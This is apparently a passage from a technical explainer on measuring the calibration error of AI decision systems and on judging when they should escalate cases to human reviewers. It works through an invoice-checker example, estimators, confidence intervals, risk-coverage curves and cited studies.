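Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards for nine recent releases of well-known language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. The review was meant as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases. The GPT-4 report did discuss calibration, but developers dropped the practice in later releases. A company that builds an invoice checker on one of these models will have to measure its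 calibration itself.

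## How sample size and binning distort the number

The invoice checker's ECE of 0.05 comes from one test on 1,000 invoices. Another 1,000 invoices would give a somewhat different figure, and grouping the same invoices into different bins might too. Chance differences between confidence and accuracy raise the measured ECE, while errors that cancel inside a bin lower it, so the result can be above or below the true value.

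### Why a perfect system scores above zero

Suppose a perfectly calibrated checker gives each of 100 invoices a confidence of 0.55. It will be right on 55 of them on average, but in any one test it might be right on 50 or 61. Over many tests, the signed gap between accuracy and confidence averages zero because the high and low results cancel. ECE ignores the sign, so 50 correct decisions count as a gap of 0.05 and 61 as a gap of 0.06, and the average ECE is above zero even though the checker is perfectly calibrated.

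The size of this effect in one bin follows from basic statistics. If the bin holds n independent cases and each decision is correct with probability p, the share correct varies around p with a standard deviation of σ = √(p(1−p)/n). Unless n is small, the gap roughly follows a normal distribution centred on zero, and its average absolute size is

2 ∫₀^∞ x · e^(−x²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dx = σ√(2/π).

The expected gap in the bin is therefore about

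√(2/π) × √(p(1−p)/n), where √(2/π) ≈ 0.80.

If the invoice checker were perfectly calibrated at all five confidence levels, 1,000 invoices would give these gaps on average:

| Confidence | Invoices | Expected gap from chance | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.0040 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 0.038 | 0.0038 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 0.024 | 0.0049 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 0.020 | 0.0040 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 0.009 | 0.0035 |
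| All | 1,000 | | 0.020 |

A perfectly calibrated checker would therefore have a measured ECE of about 0.02, with a standard deviation of about 0.007 from one test to the next. The measured ECE of 0.05 is more than four standard deviations higher, so it is good evidence of miscalibration. With only 100 invoices in the same proportions, each expected gap would be √10 times as large and the perfectly calibrated checker's ECE would average about 0.06, so a measured 0.05 would be very weak evidence of miscalibration.

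A tester can get the same baseline for any set of bins by simulation. A program keeps the recorded confidences, randomly marks each decision as correct with a probability equal to its confidence, and computes the ECE. After a few thousand repetitions, the tester can see how often a perfectly calibrated system would have an ECE at least as high as the real system's.

Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated model, with confidences modelled on those of an image classifier. With 200 cases and 15 equal-width bins, the model regularly appeared to have a large calibration error. In a second simulation, they needed over 10,000 cases to detect a miscalibration of 2%, and with fewer than 500 they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. These figures are only a rough guide for other systems, because the second simulation measured root-mean-square error and spread confidences evenly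 from 0 to 1, which makes outcomes noisier than in the invoice data.

The upward bias is largest for well-calibrated systems. If a bin's true gap is much larger than the chance variation, the measured gap rarely changes sign from test to test, so high and low results mostly cancel, as they do in the signed gap. Measured ECE therefore falls by less than the true calibration error when a team improves a system's calibration.

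### Errors that cancel inside a bin

The previous section's checker with reversed accuracies was 87.5% accurate at a confidence of 0.75, 72.5% accurate at 0.85 and perfectly calibrated elsewhere, which gave it an ECE of 0.05. If the tester uses bins of width 0.2 starting at 0.5, the two levels share a bin with a mean confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 80%. The ECE is then zero, but the checker still acts on the wrong 200 invoices when the threshold is 0.80. Testing more invoices would not reveal the problem, because the two calibration errors cancel as a result of the binning, not chance.

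In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) construct a more extreme case. Accuracy alternates between 0.2 above and 0.2 below the confidence, in 25 cycles across the range. The true mean squared error is 0.04, but they prove that measuring with ten bins can detect at most 40% of it. Real systems are unlikely to alternate so regularly, but the example shows that a tester can't know how many bins are enough without knowing the pattern of errors.

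### How many bins to use

Overconfidence and underconfidence are less likely to cancel out within narrow bins, but each bin holds fewer cases, so chance gaps between confidence and accuracy are larger. If the invoice checker's confidences were continuous and the company split each of its five bins into ten, a perfectly calibrated checker's average ECE would rise from 0.02 to about 0.06. Cutting the sample to 100 invoices would raise it by the same amount.

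Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive a limit on the combined error. For B equal-width bins and n test cases, the average difference between measured and true ECE is at most

(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / n).

The first term accounts for detail lost inside bins and shrinks as B grows, while the second accounts for chance and grows with B. L is the fastest rate at which accuracy can change with confidence, so the bound assumes that accuracy never jumps. It also assumes that confidences vary continuously.

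The number of bins that minimises the bound grows in proportion to n^(1/3), so ten times as many cases call for only about twice as many bins. With that choice, the bound falls in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many cases, compared with four times for the standard error of an ordinary average. With L = 1 and 1,000 cases, the best choice is about 23 bins, and the bound is still 0.27. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst-case bound, but the slow improvement is a limitation. Futami and Fujisawa also show that binning cannot exploit a smoother relationship between confidence and accuracy, which other methods can use to converge faster.

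Bin edges matter most when confidences cluster on a few values, as the stated confidences of language models often do. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 mostly gave values such as 90, 95 and 100 on a standard knowledge test. The model's ECE differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, because small changes moved large groups of answers across an edge. For such a system, the simplest solution is to give each common value its own bin, as in the invoice example. Errors at different confidence levels then cannot cancel, and only chance variation remains.

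### Why exact ECE can jump

Very narrow bins also cause a problem because, as ECE is defined, tiny changes in confidence can change it a lot. The checker that gives every invoice a confidence of 0.78 and is right on 78% of them has an ECE of zero. Suppose its confidence changes to 0.7801 on the 780 invoices it gets right and to 0.7799 on the 220 it gets wrong. Accuracy is then 100% among invoices at 0.7801, a gap of about 0.22, and zero among those at 0.7799, a gap of about 0.78. The exact ECE rises to 0.78 × 0.22 + 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.34, although no confidence changed by more than 0.0001.

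With ten equal-width bins, the two values share a bin and the measured ECE stays near zero. With 50 bins, an edge at 0.78 separates them and the measured ECE jumps to 0.34. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example around 0.5, in which the result depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. It also notes that a neural network may give almost every case a slightly different confidence, so exact ECE could greatly overstate the network's distance from calibration.

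Testers also cannot estimate exact ECE reliably without further assumptions, because they may never see two cases with the same confidence. Chatterjee and Barber restate a known result for the squared version of ECE. If a system's possible confidences include an interval around 0.5, then for every estimator, the average estimate is wrong by at least 0.125 under some pattern of outcomes, however many cases the tester collects.

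Exact ECE does have one important advantage, which is that a low value makes the confidences safe to use in later decisions. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, list this among four properties that a calibration measure should have. ECE has only this one, and they know of no measure that has all four.

### Alternative estimators

#### Subtracting the effect of chance

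The *debiased estimator* squares the gap in each bin and subtracts an estimate of the part due to chance, a(1−a)/(n−1), where a is the share correct and n is the number of cases in the bin. For the invoice checker, this lowers the mean squared error from 0.0025 to about 0.0016, and the root-mean-square error from 0.05 to 0.039. With 100 invoices and the same shares correct, the correction is about 0.010, which makes the result negative. A negative result is usually reported as zero, meaning that no miscalibration was detectable in the data.

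This correction makes finer bins usable. In an experiment in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), researchers who wanted an error below 1.5% could confidently use 100 bins with the debiased estimator, but only 15 with the ordinary one. The debiased estimator doesn't correct for cancellation, because it doesn't change the bins.

Roelofs and colleagues proposed the *monotone-sweep estimator*, which sets the number of bins from the data. It starts with two equal-count bins, adds more until accuracy falls from one bin to the next, and uses the last bin count before the fall. In simulations based on ten image classifiers, its average absolute bias was 0.347, compared with 0.504 for the debiased estimator. It also led to the right choice of method for correcting the confidences in 7 of the 10 cases, compared with 3 for ordinary ECE. The debiased estimator did better when the model was perfectly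 calibrated.

The sweep assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. All the simulated models met this assumption, which favoured the method. The checker with the reversed accuracies at 0.75 and 0.85 violates the assumption. If that checker's mistakes are spread evenly within each level, the sweep stops at four bins and gives an ECE of 0.025, half the true value. A company needs to find any such fall in accuracy before it sets a threshold, so the sweep is a poor choice unless the table of bins supports its assumption. Researchers still use it for language models, for example in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026).

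#### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues avoid the jump by measuring *distance from calibration*, the smallest average change to the confidences that would make the system perfectly calibrated. In the example above, this distance is at most 0.0001, since moving every confidence back to 0.78 would calibrate it perfectly.

Computing this distance exactly can be impractical. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general method. Błasiok and colleagues identify three measures that approximate the distance and can be estimated efficiently. They recommend two for practical use, one based on bins of random width and position and one based on a weighting function called the Laplace kernel. The third, *smooth calibration error*, weights errors by a function that can change only gradually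 with confidence, so opposite errors at nearly equal confidences offset each other. Exact ECE instead counts errors at 0.7799 and 0.7801 as separate gaps, even when they have opposite signs.

A popular related measure, *smooth ECE*, starts from the difference between outcome and confidence in each case, where the outcome is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. It uses a bell-shaped weighting to average these differences over nearby confidences, then averages the absolute values of the results. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the tester does not have to choose the width of the weighting, because the method sets it equal to the smooth ECE itself.

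The approximations are loose. A measure that uses only confidences and outcomes can at best narrow the true distance to a range between a value and roughly its square root, so a reading of 0.10 might mean a distance anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.10. A low smooth calibration error also gives only a weak guarantee about ECE. According to an inequality in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025), if accuracy changes no faster than confidence, a smooth calibration error of 0.01 ensures only that ECE is below 0.71.

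Błasiok and colleagues suggest that testers who still want to use ordinary binned ECE shift all the bin edges by the same random amount and add the average bin width to the result. The sum is an upper limit on the distance from calibration. For the invoice checker it is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, which is safe but not very informative.

#### Testing a correction on held-out cases

Ordinary ECE uses the same cases to find each gap and to measure it, so it counts gaps that arise by chance as real miscalibration. Berta and colleagues separate the two steps in V-ECE. They divide the test data into five parts and use four to learn whether confidence at each level is too high or too low. They then measure the error in that direction on the fifth part, repeat this with each part held out in turn, and average the results.

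Suppose the first step uses four fifths of the invoices and estimates that 0.95 is too high. For each held-out invoice at that level, the method records 0.95 minus the outcome, which averages about 0.05 for this checker. For a perfectly calibrated system, the average would be zero whether the first step had estimated too high or too low. For an imperfect system, a wrong estimate of the direction can only lower the result. On average, V-ECE therefore never exceeds the true error, apart from a small increase when testers replace negative results with zero.

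Berta and colleagues compared estimators on 176 two-class classifiers, using simulated outcomes so that they knew the true errors. Most methods that reuse the same cases overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the tests, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of V-ECE. The default V-ECE estimate was typically 84% of the true error. Its overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins, which tends to overestimate. Smooth ECE and some other methods that reuse the same cases were better at ranking models by calibration, since overestimating every model's error by a similar amount doesn't change their order. Many of the classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, so the comparison might differ for classifiers with larger errors.

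#### Comparing neighbours

Chatterjee and Barber's method needs no bins and has no settings to choose. It sorts the cases by confidence, writes rᵢ for the outcome minus the confidence in case i, and computes

rankECE = (1/n) × (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + … + rₙ₋₁rₙ).

In a perfectly calibrated system, the differences between outcome and confidence in neighbouring cases are unrelated, so their products average zero. If confidence is too high in some region, neighbouring differences there tend to both be negative, so their products are positive on average. The resulting estimate of the mean squared calibration error is, on average, never above the true value and at most (V + 1)/n below it, where n is the number of cases and V is the total rise and fall of the gap between accuracy and confidence across the range.

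The preprint tests the method on four sentiment classifiers and 50,000 Amazon reviews, using samples of 100 to 10,000. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the method's estimates were closer to the reference value than binned estimates were. Estimates from n/20 bins stayed too high, and ten bins worked for only two of the four classifiers.

Those averages show low bias, but a company has only one sample, and a single estimate can be very noisy. On the 1,000 invoices, with ties in confidence broken at random, the paper's large-sample test would detect miscalibration at the 5% level only if rankECE exceeded about 0.008. The checker's true mean squared error is 0.0025, so the test would usually miss the miscalibration. Ordinary ECE detects it easily because each bin pools at least 100 invoices, whereas rankECE compares each invoice only with its neighbours. Bins and a simulated baseline work better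 for a system with a handful of confidence values. The ranking method is more useful with large samples and continuous confidences.

### Confidence intervals

The usual way to show sampling error is the *bootstrap*. The tester draws 1,000 invoices at random from the original 1,000, allowing duplicates, and recomputes the measure. The tester does this thousands of times, and the range that contains the middle 95% of the results is a 95% confidence interval.

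The bootstrap works well for the signed gap. For the invoice checker, it would give an interval close to the standard formula's +0.04 ± 0.025. Because the interval excludes zero, the company can be fairly sure that the checker is overconfident on average.

ECE is more difficult because the original sample already contains chance gaps and resampling adds more, so the resampled values tend to be too high. They are also almost never zero, even for a perfectly calibrated system. An interval of 0.03 to 0.08 therefore does not prove miscalibration, and the tester still needs the simulated baseline. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) offers an alternative that uses the debiased estimator and requires no resampling. It has special rules near zero, so the interval can include zero when the data are consistent with perfect calibration. The method is valid for large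 samples.

#### Several decisions from one case

All these calculations assume the cases are independent. Suppose the company had instead tested five decisions on each of 200 invoices, such as whether to pay, which tax code applies and which department is responsible. A badly scanned invoice could cause errors in all five, so the 1,000 decisions would provide less information than one decision on each of 1,000 invoices.

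When each case contains m decisions whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.25, the variance doubles, and the interval for the signed gap widens to about 0.005 to 0.075. If the five decisions in a case share a confidence level, the baseline ECE also rises, from 0.020 to almost 0.03. Ignoring the grouping therefore makes chance gaps look like miscalibration.

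The solution is to resample whole cases. *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a test of medical decision support in which one patient can yield several decisions, uses this procedure:

1. Draw as many patients as there are in the data, allowing repeats.
2. Keep every decision that belongs to each drawn patient.
3. Recompute the measure on all these decisions.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

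The same procedure works for invoices, and *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) applies it to 2,000 decisions from 400 cases. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares language models' research ideas, resampling 200 groups instead of 1,200 individual comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%. The models' ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

Some data have more than one level of grouping. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) first resamples its 53 "runners", the units that produced the results, and then the cases within each runner. A company whose invoices come from repeat suppliers could resample the suppliers and then each supplier's invoices, since one supplier's unusual layout may cause the same mistake on many of its invoices.

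With few cases, even the grouped bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on 15 analytical cases, checked this by simulation. Its 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only 91% of the time with 12 cases and 92% with 15. Intervals based on the t distribution, which allows for small samples, contained it 93% to 95% of the time.

The bootstrap also fails when every decision in a group is correct, as can happen in a bin near 1.0. Every resample then has 100% accuracy, so the interval has no width. For 20 correct decisions out of 20, *DMAIC-Bench* gives an exact 95% lower limit of 86%, assuming the decisions are independent.

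## Judging whether each escalation was right

Calibration error describes a system's confidence scores. To find out whether the system passed the right cases to a person, a tester also needs a standard for when it should have escalated. There are three main candidates:

- by *outcome*, the system should have escalated if its own decision would have been wrong;
- by *written policy*, it should have escalated if the organisation's rules required a person to decide the case;
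- by *expected cost*, it should have escalated if the chance of error was high enough to make acting more expensive, on average, than escalating.

### One invoice, three standards

Suppose the company's rules send every invoice above €10,000 to a clerk. The checker approves a €12,000 invoice by itself with a confidence of 0.95, and an auditor later finds that the approval was correct. The checker was right to act if judged by outcome, but it missed an escalation under the written policy. To apply the expected-cost standard, suppose also that a wrong action costs as much as six escalations and that the checker is wrong on 10% of invoices at this confidence. Acting then costs 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 escalations on average, which is less than the cost of one escalation, so the checker was right to act by this standard too.

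If the auditor had instead found a mistake, the invoice would count as a missed escalation when judged by outcome. The other two results would not change, because neither depends on how this invoice turned out.

The outcome standard, the hindsight test from the first section, mixes judgement with luck and needs the true answer for every case. The policy standard needs only the rules and a record of what happened. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into programs, includes a rule for customer-service chats. The agent should connect a user with a person once the user has made a request and then repeated it at least three times without a resolution. The agent fails if it doesn't connect such a user or if it connects one who hasn't reached that point. The rule leaves room for interpretation, because a message doesn't count as a repeat if it adds new information that changes the situation.

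A policy standard measures compliance, so it is only as good as the policy. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), for example, scores models against one author's study policy, not clinicians' judgements. A rule can also reflect costs that a simple calculation leaves out. A mistake on a €12,000 invoice may cost as much as 50 escalations. A 10% chance of error is then far too high to skip escalation, and the expected-cost standard gives the same result as the rule.

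The expected-cost standard is the fairest to the system because it uses only the chance of error at the time of the choice. But the tester has to estimate that chance independently. If the tester used the system's own confidence, any system that followed its threshold would get a perfect score, no matter how overconfident it was.

### The threshold for a perfect reviewer

The expected-cost standard leads directly to a threshold. Let one escalation cost 1, including the clerk's time and any cost of the delay. Let a wrong action cost R, the *cost ratio*, and a correct action cost nothing. If the system is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p)R on average. Escalating to a reviewer who is always right costs 1. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

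1 < (1 − p)R, or p < 1 − 1/R.

A cost ratio R of 2 gives a threshold of 0.5, a ratio of 10 gives 0.9 and a ratio of 50 gives 0.98. If R is 1 or less, escalation is never the better choice. The threshold is the one from Chow's rule in the first section, with 1/R as the penalty for a rejection.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this threshold minimises expected cost for a perfectly calibrated system. They also consider a system whose confidence is too high by a constant μ. It behaves as if its threshold were 1 − 1/R − μ, and its expected cost rises as μ moves away from zero in either direction.

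For the rest of this section, the invoice company has a cost ratio of 6, which gives a threshold of 0.833. The checker gives no invoice a confidence between 0.75 and 0.85, so it acts on the same 600 invoices as it did with a threshold of 0.80. But it is overconfident by 0.05 near the threshold, so a confidence of 0.833 corresponds to a true accuracy of only about 0.783. It therefore acts on the invoices at 0.85 confidence, although it is right on only 80% of them.

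### Missed and unnecessary escalations

A table with four cells is enough to judge the checker by outcome:

| | Checker right | Checker wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted | 520 | 80 | 600 |
| Escalated | 260 | 140 | 400 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The *missed escalation rate* is the share of the checker's wrong decisions that it acted on. Here it is 80 of 220, or 36%. Its 95% interval is wide, from about 30% to 43%, because only 220 invoices count towards the rate. The *unnecessary share* is the share of escalated invoices that the checker would have got right. Here it is 260 of 400, or 65%.

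Rates with other denominators measure different things. Dividing the 80 missed escalations by the 600 invoices acted on gives the accepted-set error of 13.3%. Dividing the 260 unnecessary escalations by the 780 correct decisions gives 33%. A report that gives a figure such as "13% missed" or "33% unnecessary" should therefore always state the denominator.

An unnecessary share of 65% can be justified at a cost ratio of 6, where one mistake costs as much as six escalations. The 400 escalations prevented 140 mistakes, which would have cost as much as 840 escalations. Among cases exactly at the threshold, a perfectly calibrated system is right five times out of six, so even an unnecessary share close to 83% can result from sensible choices.

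If the clerk is always right, the checker's choices have a total cost of 80 × 6 + 400 = 880. This is less than the cost of acting on every invoice (220 × 6 = 1,320) or escalating every invoice (1,000).

The same record gives very different counts when escalations are judged by expected cost, using the measured accuracy at each confidence level. All 200 invoices at 0.85 are missed escalations, because the checker's accuracy there is 80%, which is below the threshold. None of the 400 escalations is unnecessary, because accuracy is at most 70% at each of the escalated levels. The 40 mistakes at 0.95 are not missed escalations, because to catch them the company would have to send the clerk all 400 invoices at that level, spending 400 to avoid a loss of 240.

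The expected-cost standard also shows how much each kind of failure matters. Acting on the 200 invoices at 0.85 cost 240, and escalating them would have cost 200. The checker's 200 wrong choices therefore lost the company only 40, because all of these invoices were close to the threshold.

### Risk-coverage curves

The table describes one threshold. To compare systems before choosing a threshold, testers use the *risk-coverage curve*, which shows the accepted-set error at every level of coverage. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines both quantities formally. Let g be 1 for a case on which the system acts and 0 for one it escalates, and let ℓ be 1 if its decision is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

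coverage = E[g] and risk = E[ℓ × g] / E[g],

where E is the average over all cases. Other definitions of ℓ can give some mistakes more weight than others.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes how to compute the curve from test data:

1. Sort the n cases from most to least confident.
2. After the first i cases, record i/n as the coverage.
3. Divide the number of wrong decisions so far by i and record the result as the risk.
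4. Repeat for every i from 1 to n.

The invoice checker has only five confidence levels, so only five points on its curve correspond to thresholds that the company can actually set:

| Lowest confidence acted on | Coverage | Wrong decisions acted on | Risk | Wrong decisions if escalation were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40% | 40 | 10.0% | 88 |
| 0.85 | 60% | 80 | 13.3% | 132 |
| 0.75 | 80% | 140 | 17.5% | 176 |
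| 0.65 | 90% | 180 | 20.0% | 198 |
| 0.55 | 100% | 220 | 22.0% | 220 |

Random escalation is the natural baseline. If the company sent the clerk 400 invoices chosen at random, the checker would be wrong on 22% of the remaining 600, or about 132. The missed escalation rate would be 60%, and 312 of the 400 escalations would be unnecessary. The total cost would be 132 × 6 + 400 = 1,192, compared with 880 when the company escalates by the checker's confidence. A perfect ranking would put all 220 mistakes among the 400 escalated invoices and let none through. Escalating by confidence lets through 52 fewer mistakes than random escalation, a reduction of 39%.

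If a system escalates cases at random, its missed rate is one minus its escalation rate. A system that escalates 90% of its cases will have a missed rate of about 10% even if its confidence scores are useless. A missed rate therefore means little unless the report also gives the share of cases escalated.

The *area under the risk-coverage curve*, or AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage from 0 to 1, and lower values are better. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) explains that random escalation gives the same risk at every coverage, so its AURC equals the overall error rate. For the invoices, that is 0.22. The checker's AURC is about 0.135 if invoices with the same confidence are ordered randomly. A perfect ranking of the same decisions would give 0.026.

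AURC depends on overall accuracy as well as on the ranking. A more accurate system can have a lower AURC even if its confidence scores are worse at separating its mistakes from its correct answers. Excess AURC is meant to correct for this by subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking, which gives about 0.109 for the checker. But according to *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), excess AURC is still sensitive to overall accuracy. AUROC is a better measure of ranking alone.

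AURC also gives every level of coverage equal weight, even levels no company would install the checker for, such as acting on 5% of invoices. A more practical summary is the highest coverage that keeps the risk below a chosen limit. The checker can act on 60% of invoices with a limit of 15%, and on 40% with a limit of 10%.

Two systems with almost the same accuracy can differ greatly on such a measure. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patient records. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of them and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. For the agent and its reviewers together to reach 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 had to escalate 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. These rates depend on how often the reviewers are assumed to be right.

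### When the reviewer can be wrong

So far the clerk has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that the reviewer is right with probability h. An escalation then costs 1 for the review plus (1 − h)R for the reviewer's own mistakes. The system should escalate if

1 + (1 − h)R < (1 − p)R, or p < h − 1/R.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same threshold for a small language model that escalates to a larger one. If the small model has not finished its answer, the threshold is higher, because escalating also saves the cost of finishing. The derivation assumes that the larger model is equally likely to succeed on every case.

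A less reliable reviewer lowers the threshold. With R = 6, the threshold is 0.833 for a perfect clerk, 0.783 for one who is right 95% of the time, and 0.733 for one who is right 90% of the time. If the clerk is right 90% of the time and the company still escalates 400 invoices, 40 of the clerk's decisions are wrong and the total cost rises from 880 to 1,120. If h, the clerk's accuracy, is below about 0.82, escalating those 400 invoices costs more than letting the checker decide everything.

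If only the number of mistakes matters, the break-even point is lower. Review then helps whenever the reviewer is right more often than the system would have been on the escalated cases, which for the invoices means more than 65% of the time. In the simulations of *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study, the break-even accuracy was 93%, because the model was right on most of the cases it escalated. Overall accuracy was 92.7% without review, 93.6% with reviewers who were right 95% of the time, and 91.3% with reviewers who were right 90% of the time.

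A system can account for a weak reviewer, but this does not remove the problem. In the same study, when reviewers were right only 70% of the time, a policy that allowed for their mistakes escalated 36.8% of cases instead of 44.0% and cut costs by about a fifth. Accuracy was still only 84.2%, well below the accuracy with no review.

When a company does not know h, it can calculate how high h would have to be. Chatrath and colleagues write the reliability of the combined system as

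reliability = coverage × accuracy when acting + (1 − coverage) × h.

For the invoices, this is 0.52 + 0.4h. If the company wants 90% of final decisions to be correct, the clerk must be right on at least 95% of the escalated invoices, which an audit can check. Chatrath and colleagues set a stricter requirement by applying the target to the lower end of a confidence interval.

### Reviewers on harder cases

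The formulas above use a single value for h, but a system escalates the cases that are difficult for it, and these may be difficult for reviewers too. A clerk who is right on 97% of all invoices might do much worse on badly scanned ones.

Konuk, Welch and colleagues had the data to check this in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*. Their dataset contains ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, and about 14 doctors assessed each examination. The correct diagnosis came from tissue samples. Both the doctors and the models made more errors on cases where the model was uncertain. The doctors' error rate rose more slowly, so they did better than the model when its confidence was below a certain level.

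If h varies from case to case, the rule becomes p < h(x) − 1/R, where h(x) is the reviewer's chance of being right on case x, and a single threshold may no longer be best. Suppose the clerk is right on 95% of the invoices at 0.75 but only 70% of those at 0.55, perhaps because the scans are illegible. At 0.75, the checker is right 70% of the time, which is below 0.95 − 0.167 = 0.783, so it should escalate. At 0.55, it is right 60% of the time, which is above 0.70 − 0.167 = 0.533, so it should act. Acting on an invoice at 0.55 costs 2.4 on average, while escalating it costs 2.8. The checker should keep the invoices it is less often right about, because the clerk is too little help on them to justify the cost of a review. In practice, the company would do better to ask the supplier for a new scan.

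*Learning to defer* builds this comparison into training. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) describes its usual loss function, which penalizes the system for the person's mistakes on escalated cases and adds a fixed penalty for each escalation. The system learns to choose whichever decision-maker it predicts will do better, but training requires examples of the person's decisions.

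Reviewer errors also change how testers should draw the risk-coverage curve. Konuk and colleagues point out that the ordinary curve ignores what happens to escalated cases, so for a well-ranked system it always makes more escalation look better. They instead plot the *joint risk*, the share of all final decisions that are wrong, whoever made them. If the clerk is right on 85% of invoices at every confidence level, the joint risk changes as follows:

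| Coverage | Checker's mistakes | Clerk's mistakes | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 220 | 0 | 22% |
| 80% | 140 | 30 | 17% |
| 60% | 80 | 60 | 14% |
| 40% | 40 | 90 | 13% |
| 0% | 0 | 150 | 15% |

The joint risk is lowest when the checker acts on 40% of invoices. Sending those invoices to the clerk too would add 20 mistakes, because the checker is more accurate than the clerk at 0.95. If invoices were escalated at random, the joint risk would fall in a straight line from 22% to 15% as more went to the clerk, and it would be 17.8% at 40% coverage.

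In the ultrasound study, every joint system did better than the doctors alone and the model alone, provided that the researchers chose a suitable threshold. On images from unfamiliar machines, the joint systems improved the F1 score, a measure that combines missed tumours with false alarms, by about 4% while using 75% less of the doctors' time. The best coverage ranged from 60% to 95%, depending on the method of estimating confidence. However, the doctors had assessed the images beforehand and did not know which ones were difficult for the model.

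#### The effect of being handed a case

Knowing that a system has escalated a case can change how a reviewer decides it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments for three possible causes. They decided three cases alone and then six with an AI tool. The tool showed one group all its predictions. For the other group, it withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

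The researchers compared decisions on conditions for which the tool had flagged its prediction as potentially harmful, most of which were wrong:

| | Alone | AI prediction shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferring brought unneeded treatments back to their normal level, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments. They may have taken a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it was not. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, while the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Every clinician decided the unaided cases first, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the comparison. The study was a survey, so the decisions did not affect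 real patients.

If this result holds elsewhere, a company that measures its clerk's accuracy on ordinary invoices will overestimate h. What the hand-off tells people also matters. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports experiments with wildlife conservation data that varied what people were told about an escalated case. People did significantly better when the system told them it had deferred but did not reveal its prediction. The invoice company could test hand-offs with and without the prediction on its clerk.

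The reason for an escalation can matter as much as its difficulty. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a field experiment that Alibaba ran on its Taobao shopping platform in August 2024. Customer-service workers supervised an AI agent and took over when a monitoring algorithm flagged a chat or they saw a problem themselves. The researchers matched these chats with similar ones that people had handled from the start.

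When the algorithm escalated a chat because the request was beyond the agent's abilities, customers' ratings and the share who came back with the same problem did not differ significantly from those in the matched chats. When it escalated because the customer was frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale, and the share who came back was 6 percentage points higher. Workers also sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions in these chats. When workers started the escalation themselves, ratings were 0.52 points lower. Alibaba randomly assigned workers to the experiment but did not randomly assign chats to types of escalation, so the frustrated customers may have differed in ways that the matching missed.

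A reviewer's mistake on an escalated case is often final. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. In its combined design, cases the AI flags go to a reviewer, and the rest remain eligible for ordinary review. This design was more vulnerable to reviewers failing to correct flagged errors than to the AI failing to flag them, because ordinary review could still catch an error the AI had missed, but nobody checked a flagged case again after the reviewer.

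To measure h directly, an auditor should recheck a random sample of escalated cases after the reviewer has decided them under normal working conditions. The reviewer's own decisions cannot serve as the true answers, and using them that way would also distort the counts of missed and unnecessary escalations. Suppose the clerk is right on 90% of the 400 escalated invoices, whether or not the checker was right. The clerk would disagree with the checker on 126 of its 140 mistakes and on 26 of its 260 correct decisions. The company would count 152 necessary escalations, close to the true 140, but it would misclassify 40 of the 400 escalations.

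### Where language models set the threshold

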